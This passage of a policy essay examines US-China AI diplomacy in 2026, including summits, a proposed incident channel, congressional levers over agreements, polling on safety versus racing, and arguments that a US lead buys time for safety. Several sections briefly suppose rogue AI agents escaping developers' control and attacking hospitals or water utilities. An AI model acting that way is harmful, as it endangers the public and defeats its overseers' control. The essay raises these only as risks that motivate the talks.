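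Trump's officials returned to the subject in 2026. Trump travelled to Beijing for a summit in May, amid press reports that the two governments were considering official AI talks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended that summit and the next one, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The hawks' objections at this point were mild. Senator Jim Banks, for example, warned only against a "grand bargain" on AI.

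Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and he used the race frame as forcefully as anyone in Congress. In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A week later he was open to discussing risks that both countries face (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). In his case, at least, the race frame did not rule out talks with China. The tough language may have protected him from looking weak, or he may have believed both that the race mattered and that the shared risks were worth discussing.

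Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York the following weekend, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within those talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used the phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive" for the trade consultations as a whole.

In Geneva, diplomats and security officials had handled AI. Moving it into the trade talks gave the subject to two senior officials who were already preparing deals for Trump and Xi to approve. The move also tied AI to tariffs, and the commerce ministry said the follow-up work would stay in the trade channel. If the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too. Beijing has linked unrelated subjects before, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

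As the September summit approached, the hawks became more vocal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned Trump against concessions on technology. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, worried about diplomacy with Xi in general, because stability might hold back American responses while Chinese pressure continued. It wanted Washington to define a stable relationship as one without Chinese coercion, "not merely the continuation of leader-level dialogue". Diplomacy could hold back AI policy too, if officials delayed a new export control to avoid disrupting the next meeting.

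### What the September summit produced

The main American text is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published late on 25 September. AI was one of many items. The presidents also opposed tolls on international waterways and agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

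The White House announced that the two governments would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, as Trump already did. They would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for "SI incidents". Berkowitz reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone.

The two sides made no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), and they announced no inspections or other verification. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Beijing sounded more enthusiastic. It called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*,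 2026).

The governments also did not say publicly what counts as an incident. Bessent wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. By mid-November neither had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington might see that as a crime for the police, an embarrassment for the company or an incident to report, and Beijing might disagree.

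A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more precise model. Each country promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Officials on both sides knew which incidents they had to report. AI incidents are harder to define because they range from a leaked password to an attack on a power grid. Companies also usually learn of them before governments do.

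A channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also said that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two sides' differences.

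Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They held hands and briefly hugged but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), emphasized an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the kind of language Heritage had warned about.

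Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI. Xi urged the US and China to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. He could oppose global rules and still want a deal with China, but his talk of guardrails was a change from his reluctance in September.

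Bessent gave the details on television that day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not.

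The Lima statement covers one decision and requires human control of it. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions but requires only that humans be involved, which could describe a general who studies every strike or an operator with ten seconds to approve a list. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The details come from Bessent's interview, and the two governments don't appear to have published an agreed text. The United States also gave up little by agreeing, because Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

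It is unclear whether the dialogue met by November as planned. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and the presidents did discuss AI there. But he described an understanding between two leaders, not a working session where officials compared testing methods. If officials held such a session, neither government has publicised its results.

Washington kept adding restrictions throughout these weeks, but Beijing did not quit the talks over them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new curbs on AI chips among the strains on the relationship, and Udinmwen reports that the United States was tightening a ban on Chinese companies. Bessent himself argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. By then, hawks in Congress were focused on Nvidia and the chip bills.

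### A weak test of the race frame

The 2026 talks went slightly better than the 2024 talks in Geneva, even though the rhetoric about a race was louder and Congress was closer to banning chip sales by law. The two governments agreed to keep meeting and to set up a channel for warnings, neither of which the Geneva talks had produced. This suggests that race rhetoric does not by itself prevent cooperation. But AI had also become more capable and more dangerous, which gave both governments stronger reasons to talk, so the rhetoric may still have slowed the talks.

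The talks also required little of either side. A hawk who believes the United States must beat China to superintelligence loses nothing when officials compare testing methods, so hawks had little reason to use their political influence to stop the talks. Republicans were reluctant to criticise Trump in any case. The same talks might have met much more resistance under a Democratic president, though Congress did not stop the Geneva meeting under Biden.

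In September the resistance to guardrails came from the White House. Trump's reason was to preserve American leadership, which is the same reason people give when they describe AI as a race with China. A president who thinks this way will ask for little in talks, so hawks in Congress won't have to block anything.

### What a president can do alone

The president can talk to foreign governments without permission from Congress. He can also sign *executive agreements*, which bind the United States internationally without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Most of the country's international agreements since the Second World War have taken this form or something close to it. The 1963 hotline to Moscow and the 1971 promise to report nuclear accidents were both executive agreements. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the administration to send such agreements to Congress, and since 2023 it has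 also covered important non-binding documents. Hawks in Congress can therefore read and criticise what the president signs, but the act doesn't give them a vote on it.

A 1961 law narrows this freedom by barring the government from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with approval from Congress. A pause that covered the Pentagon's AI systems might well fall under this law. One that covered only commercial models probably wouldn't, although banks and armies can use the same model.

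The president also needs legal power over American companies. Export controls, which the administration used against Anthropic's models in June, apply to technology that leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so they would be a poor basis for limiting the size of models that a company trains and uses within the United States. A binding limit on training would probably need a new law, and Congress can block one by not passing it.

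| What the president might agree to | Does Congress have to approve it? | How hawks could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks or a channel for warnings | No | Ban the agencies involved from spending money on it |
| A statement of principle, such as the one made in Lima | No | Hardly at all, though a later president can drop it |
| Exchanges of testing methods | No | A spending ban, or a law against sharing AI research with China |
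| More chips for China in return for restraint | Not at present | A ban on sales, or a law that lets Congress review licences |
| Binding limits on training by American companies | Probably, by passing a new law | Either chamber can refuse; 41 senators can prevent a vote |
| A treaty | Yes, by two thirds of the Senate | 34 senators can vote no |

The Senate's record on arms treaties suggests that an AI treaty with China could struggle to win the two-thirds vote it would need. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, so the ban lacked even a simple majority. In 2010 the Senate approved the New START arms treaty with Russia by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. That treaty had strong support from military leaders and continued a system of inspections that both countries had used for years, whereas an AI treaty would have to create a new one.

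Hawks can also let one agreement through and restrict the next. In 1972 Richard Nixon asked Congress to approve a temporary limit on American and Soviet missiles. Both chambers did so by large majorities, but Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, added a demand that no future treaty leave the United States with inferior forces. When approving an AI agreement, Congress might similarly demand that any later one preserve America's lead, and China would have little reason to accept that.

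### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA, is the closest thing to a ban on cooperation with China in a single technology. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, put it into a 2011 spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it. It forbids NASA to spend money on working "bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress can authorise exceptions, and NASA can also proceed if it certifies in advance that a project won't pass on sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses.

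The amendment also covers the White House science office, which helps write the administration's AI policy. In May 2011 its director at the time, John Holdren, met Chinese officials anyway. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not use its control of spending to stop the president's chosen representative from conducting diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that Holdren's office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Neither the Government Accountability Office nor a court decided the constitutional question.

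The ban has been much more effective against everyday cooperation. In 2013 NASA officials kept Chinese astronomers out of a conference in California, and several American scientists announced a boycott. Wolf wrote to NASA that his law did not cover a conference of that kind, and the agency relented. Officials who fear breaking a ban tend to avoid even contact that it allows. Some safety work still went ahead, as in 2021, when NASA and China's space agency exchanged data on their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision.

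Congress could easily apply the same method to AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has much of the government's expertise in testing models, and the same annual bill funds it, NASA and the science office. Adding the center to the Wolf Amendment would take a few words, and the center would then have to certify any bilateral exchange of testing methods with China. Bessent could still meet He Lifeng, because a different bill funds the Treasury, but he would have fewer experts to bring.

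Supporters of a ban could reasonably argue that testing methods can reveal a model's weaknesses, and that a team that knows how to measure a dangerous ability may also learn how to produce it. But the space ban doesn't show that isolation stops a rival. While the amendment was in force, China built its own space station and brought back samples from the far side of the Moon. It might have moved faster with American help, though nobody can measure by how much.

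### The Iran precedent

In 2015, while Barack Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, Congress gave itself the power to review the agreement, which he did not intend to submit as a treaty. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which passed by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House, required Obama to hand over the text and prevented him during the review from lifting sanctions that Congress had imposed.

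The 2015 Iran nuclear deal survived even though majorities in both chambers of Congress opposed it. To stop it, Congress had to pass a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The resolution never reached Obama because its supporters won 58 votes in the Senate and needed 60 to end debate.

Thirty-four senators are enough to defeat a treaty, but under the review act the same number could have saved the Iran deal by upholding Obama's veto of a resolution against it. A president who wanted an AI agreement might therefore prefer a review law to a treaty vote. Hawks would get hearings and a chance to make every member take a position, but they would probably lose unless members of the president's own party turned against him.

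Congress had power over the Iran deal because it had passed many of the sanctions. It would have similar power over a deal that offered China chips, especially if the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law. It would not have that power over an agreement in which each country promised restraint and the United States gave China nothing. To stop such an agreement, Congress would have to forbid officials to carry it out or refuse to pass the law that bound American companies.

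Even an agreement that survives a review may not last. In 2015 Tom Cotton, now the sponsor of the Chip Security Act, organised a letter in which 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the Iran deal in 2018. Chinese negotiators know this history and have reason to hesitate before giving up something permanent, such as a secret about how they train models, for a promise that may last only until the next president takes office in January 2029.

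### Cutting research ties

Some hawks want to separate American and Chinese AI research altogether. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China. It would also prohibit Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese institutions, and from investing in Chinese AI development. The bill has not become law.

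The bill targets companies, universities and individual researchers more than diplomats, so it would not stop a president from signing an agreement, but it could make the agreement much harder to carry out. If the two countries promised not to release models that help people make biological weapons, their scientists would have to agree on how to test whether a model does. Many of the people qualified to design such a test work at companies or universities. Under a broad research ban, they would need a clear exemption to share their methods with Chinese colleagues.

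An older agreement shows how hawks can shrink cooperation without ending it. The United States and China have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, Moolenaar's predecessor on the China committee, and nine other House Republicans urged the State Department to let it lapse. The Biden administration renewed it for five years in December 2024, but restricted it to basic research and excluded sensitive fields such as AI. The administration had its own security concerns, so pressure from hawks was not the only reason for these limits.

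### After the November elections

The Straits Times called the 3 November 2026 elections a "midterm humbling" for Trump, and the new Congress sits in January. More Democrats in the Senate would make a treaty with China only slightly easier to pass. Before the election, Democrats and the independents who caucus with them held 47 seats, so a treaty needed at least 20 Republican votes. If they gained five seats, it would still need 15 Republicans, more than voted for New START. Both totals depend on the whole caucus voting yes, and only 17 senators signed the September letter asking for a formal agreement.

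The elections could matter more for ordinary laws, because the majority party in the House chooses committee chairs and decides which bills reach a vote. Under Democratic control, Gregory Meeks, who led the House letter asking for AI talks, would probably chair the Foreign Affairs Committee. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, did not sign that letter and has opposed giving China advanced chips. So a Democratic House might be more supportive of talks and at least as opposed to trading chips for an agreement.

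Trump can veto a bill that interferes with his diplomacy, but hawks can attach its provisions to a bill he needs. They have already attached chip controls to the defence bill. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, for other reasons, and Congress overrode him within days. A ban on AI exchanges with China would have a better chance of passing as part of a defence bill than on its own.

Two days after the elections, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued for continuing the dialogue. He said China's leaders have as much reason as Americans do to keep "rogue AI agents" out of their computer systems and water utilities (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). His argument relies only on China's interest in protecting its own systems, so it doesn't require trust in Beijing.

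A hawk could reply that the danger to American water systems comes partly from Beijing. In 2024 US agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of American water and power companies, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a war. A government that hacks water systems could use a warning channel to blame a rogue AI for an attack it had ordered. This is a good reason to check Chinese alerts before believing them. But American officials would still want to hear about an AI agent that had escaped its developers' control, especially if its attack looked like Beijing's work and they were deciding whether to retaliate.

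## Do voters share the race frame, and does it change their views on cooperation?

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but most also say they would accept slower progress if it made AI safer. It is less clear whether they want an agreement with China. A voter could, without contradiction, want American companies to stay ahead, the government to test their models even if that takes time, and Beijing to promise similar testing. Polls often merge these separate questions or force a choice between compatible answers, which is one reason their headline results differ.

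### Wanting to lead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Forty-three per cent called it extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too important or not important at all. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats.

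RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven per cent gave it a 10 and 72 per cent gave it at least a 6. RAND's answer to whether the public shares the administration's view of AI as a must-win contest was "a resounding yes".

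The two surveys' results are closer than they look. Pew's headline figure would have been 77 per cent if it had counted everyone who called leadership at least somewhat important. Neither question covered trade-offs or whether there was a race to win. Someone who wants America to lead for the jobs, and would be happy to see China do well too, could rate leadership highly in both.

A YouGov survey for the conservative think tank American Compass (2026) let respondents reject the race frame. It polled 1,000 registered voters between 1 and 5 May. Half said that winning the AI race was very or somewhat important. The think tank's summary gives this figure as 54 per cent, but its detailed results add up to 50. A quarter chose the answer "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". Among Democrats, 35 per cent chose that answer and 21 per cent called winning very important,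 compared with 49 per cent of Republicans who called winning very important.

However, that answer combines two ideas. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but not a race could not comfortably choose it, and neither could someone who thinks the race is real and should stop. So the quarter who chose it are not all natural supporters of an AI safety agreement.

Believing that China is ahead doesn't seem to make people keener to race. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, although most experts put China's best models about half a year behind America's. Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead, and Democrats more likely than Republicans, but both groups were less likely to put great importance on US leadership. These group comparisons can't show how an individual's beliefs are related, but one would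 expect a different pattern if fear of losing were the main reason for wanting to win.

RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China leading. It concluded that the worry comes from how people see China in general, not from fears about AI. If so, the worry could fade as relations improve, and views of China have been warming. Americans rated their feelings towards the country at an average of 39 on a scale from 0 to 100 in July 2026, up from 26 in 2024, according to the Chicago Council's annual survey (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

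### Accepting slower progress for safety

When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and speed, the results range from a landslide for safety to a tie. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a landslide in a Fox News poll. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) described a Change Research poll that presented a Chinese lead as the downside of choosing safety. Politico has polled on the trade-off at least twice, for *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* and for a later story that Goddard (2026) summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about safety standards that might slow AI down.

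| Poll | Whom it asked | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters | Safe and well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster; or AI as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | MAGA voters 42–42; other Trump voters 54% for safety |
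| Politico, September 2026 | Americans in general | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down | 86% for, 9% against |

(MAGA voters are those who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement.)

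Fox News mentioned no downside to the careful approach, so anyone who chose it could assume that the United States would still stay ahead. Quinnipiac did mention one, slower development, but a slowdown sounds less alarming when no rival is named. Politico's September question stated that the United States might fall behind. Its respondents split on the question, even though 63 per cent of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

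Fear of falling behind seems to turn many voters away from safety, but we can't tell from the table how many, because the polls also differ in their samples and dates. This fear doesn't always leave voters evenly split. Change Research found that a majority supported stricter rules even if China took the lead, and more Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, the same firm had found majorities both for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's progress. Voters want both the lead and the safeguards, but most choose the safeguards if they can't have both.

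Between 24 and 28 September, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI without mentioning a trade-off. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). More than half of Republicans thought it was going too fast. Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but the two parties differed more over competition with other countries.

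The oldest voters most clearly want both US leadership in AI and protection for the public. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 or over put great importance on US leadership, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 88 per cent of the over-65s put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 66 per cent of the under-30s. Politicians would therefore be wrong to assume that the age group that cares most about US leadership must oppose regulation.

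### Wording and sponsors

Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative voters are offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development. In the survey, 57 per cent preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres without any AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent supported the ban when the alternative was data centres with safeguards.

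The wording of AIPI's main question also favoured regulation. It described regulation as stopping people from using AI to build bioweapons and stopping AI from escaping human control, and it described the alternative as leaving responsibility for illegal activity with users. Respondents chose regulation by 78 per cent to 8. An opponent of regulation would have worded the question differently, perhaps by mentioning the paperwork that small companies would face.

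AIPI had used a similar method in June 2024, when it asked 1,040 Americans to choose between moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first and taking a careful approach. TIME reported that three quarters of each party chose the careful approach. But AIPI had described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents didn't really have to choose between safety and national security.

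Other poll sponsors also have a stake in the results. American Compass wants Washington to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that want protection from AI, paid for a survey in which guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. Semafor reported the survey in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026).

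Polls whose sponsors have a stake in the result are still useful, though their questions need careful reading. AIPI's results are consistent with a May Fox News poll, run by a Democratic and a Republican firm, in which voters preferred public protection to innovation by 80 per cent to 19. Results that a sponsor wouldn't have wanted also deserve extra weight. American Compass wants to separate the American and Chinese economies, but 66 per cent of its respondents wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi that would increase economic cooperation, while 12 per cent wanted a hard line. A deal also had the support of 55 per cent of the respondents it classed as China hawks, who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales.

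The same survey found broad support for the hawks' policy on chips. American Compass told respondents that the United States was far ahead of China in chips and gave them arguments for and against selling. Fifty-eight per cent would prohibit all sales of AI chips, 33 per cent would sell only less advanced ones, and 9 per cent would sell the best. Half of Democrats and about two thirds of Republicans wanted the full ban. This is close to the agreement in Congress, but voters don't seem to share Congress's usual reason. When asked for the best argument, fewer than one in five opponents of sales chose the race against China. The most popular argument was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime.

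### Wanting an agreement with China

Poll questions about international cooperation usually leave out either China or AI. In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. They split 51 to 49 in favour of coordinating, well within the margin of error. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. The question did not name China, so respondents could have been thinking of other countries.

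In an AIPI poll, 55 per cent of respondents supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 49 per cent supported it. This is more encouraging for diplomacy than the Fox News result, but coordinating with allies can also be an alternative to dealing with Beijing, as Thomas Mahnken treated it at the June 2025 House hearing.

A July 2026 Chicago Council survey, which asked about China but not AI, found that 57 per cent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40 per cent preferred actively limiting the growth of its power. Other Republicans were closer to moderate and conservative Democrats than to MAGA Republicans. Cooperation was favoured by 57 per cent of non-MAGA Republicans and 64 per cent of moderate and conservative Democrats, whereas 63 per cent of MAGA Republicans wanted to limit China's power.

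A second survey, which the Chicago Council ran with Brookings between 25 September and 5 October, covered topics closer to an AI agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*, Brookings' *How do Americans see China?* (2026) found that most Democrats called cooperation on shared challenges such as climate change and arms control a very important goal. Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China and were uncomfortable with China becoming its equal. They might therefore accept an agreement that preserved America's lead more readily than one that let China catch up, while Beijing would presumably prefer the opposite.

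Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, asked 2,000 adults much more directly whether the US should make a serious effort to work with China against the dangers of an AI arms race, even if it meant giving up some American advantages. The question gave common safety standards as an example. On average, people weakly agreed. Because the question specified the partner, the purpose and what the US might give up, it is better evidence on this point than any of the 2026 polls above. But it predates ChatGPT, the chip controls and the current fear of AI, so it is a poor guide to how many people would agree today.

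### What experiments add

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether talk of a race changes people's minds. They randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none. The pro-nationalist article quoted a senior national security official and said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then responded to the statement about cooperation and to a second statement, that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse.

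The pro-nationalist article had little effect. The warning that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but none of the articles changed support for cooperation much. If race talk easily turned the public against cooperation, the pro-nationalist article should have reduced that support at least somewhat.

The experiment is less reassuring than it looks because everyone, including the people who got no article, first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. It therefore can't show what people would have thought if nobody had mentioned a race. The nationalist article may have added little because the introduction had already shifted people's views.

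The one clear effect needs to be replicated before anyone builds a campaign on it. With three articles and two statements, there were six chances to find an effect, so a single one could be a fluke. The Hawking article contained much the same warning as the Musk article but had no clear effect, so Musk's name or the exact phrasing may have mattered more than the danger of war.

Perhaps the most useful result, which didn't depend on the articles, is that support for cooperating with China was almost unrelated to support for investing to beat it in military AI. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that people who liked one policy always disliked the other. Only the group that read the Musk article was more likely to see the two as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race have to explain the trade-off between the two policies.

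Some evidence suggests that mentioning China changes opinion on safety rules. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 66 per cent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties. Raising the threat of China becoming the world leader reduced that support, but still only a minority favoured rapid development.

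A more recent experiment tested what kind of AI rules people want. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. In a conjoint design, respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals whose features varied at random. One proposal might promote safety through government rules at the international level, while another might promote innovation through company rules at the national level. Over many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support for a proposal.

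Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while people in China preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to support international governance because of their countries' competitive position. That would fit the critics' view of the race frame, but they didn't vary what people heard about a race, so their study can't test the explanation.

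An average near the middle could hide a partisan division rather than reflect indifference. Fox News also found Americans evenly split, with Democrats leaning one way and Republicans the other. The proposals also said only "international", so the results don't measure how support changes when the partner is China.

### Does the frame bind voters or politicians?

The race frame seems to influence politicians more than voters on safety rules. Many officials argue that regulation would let China win the race, but most voters would accept stricter rules even if they put the US lead at some risk. Only 13 per cent of Trump voters told Politico that the government should stay out of regulating AI. Quinnipiac's September poll on the congressional elections found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S.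 House* (2026)).

Politicians can ignore this because few people vote on it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Companies and investors, by contrast, care enough to pay for campaigns. Politicians may also mix mostly with people who worry less. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries, people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. That group is much broader than politicians, but it resembles the people they meet.

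Voters constrain politicians on diplomacy less than the rhetoric suggests, but they don't press for it either. A Democrat who supports talks with China agrees with the party's voters. A Republican who does so takes a greater political risk, because 61 per cent of Republicans identify with the MAGA movement and most of those want to limit China's power. Trump had already met Xi in Beijing when the Chicago Council surveyed them, so his diplomacy had not won them over. Any Republican senator asked to vote for a treaty would have to consider these voters' influence in primary elections.

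These surveys don't test how voters would react to a specific AI agreement with China once politicians began fighting over it. Respondents can support "cooperation" in a survey without giving anything up. Their support might fall if opponents said that Beijing would cheat, or rise if supporters explained how inspectors would catch violations. A better experiment would describe the same basic agreement to everyone, tell only some of them that the United States is in a race, and vary whether the deal includes inspections, whether it preserves the American lead and whether Trump or a Democrat negotiated it.

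## Does a US lead over China buy time for safety?

Some people who worry mainly about AI itself have joined the China hawks on chip controls. They think a country that is comfortably ahead can afford to slow down when its AI becomes dangerous, while a country with a rival close behind cannot. Their argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI may give whoever has it first a decisive strategic advantage.
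2. It would be worse for China's government to get there first than for the United States.
3. A large lead would let the leader slow down and make its AI safe without losing first place.
4. Chip controls and better security at AI companies would enlarge the lead.
5. Once it was clearly ahead, the United States could offer China terms.

A China hawk could accept the first two and simply want to race. AI-risk advocates are drawn to the idea that a country can use its lead to work on safety.

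### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Clark

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a US lead would buy time for safety in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and thought the United States might need to delay for six months partway through. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" some of that time, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He thought China would accept a deal only once it was clear that America would win, and would then get a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

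Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would build a lead together, keep key technology from their adversaries, and share AI's benefits with countries that joined them. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he wrote that chip controls would largely determine whether the world had one AI power or two, and that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*).

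In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, Amodei said that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its AI safe. He agreed with opponents of regulation that China would jump ahead if America slowed down without a lead. He preferred chip controls to speeding up, the other way to gain a lead, because speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

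Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the House Select Committee on China in June 2025 that winning the race was "a necessary, but not sufficient, achievement", because the country also had to get safety right. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure the 12-to-24-month lead that the company wanted. It warned that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would skip prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would also gain commercially from measures that held back its Chinese competitors.

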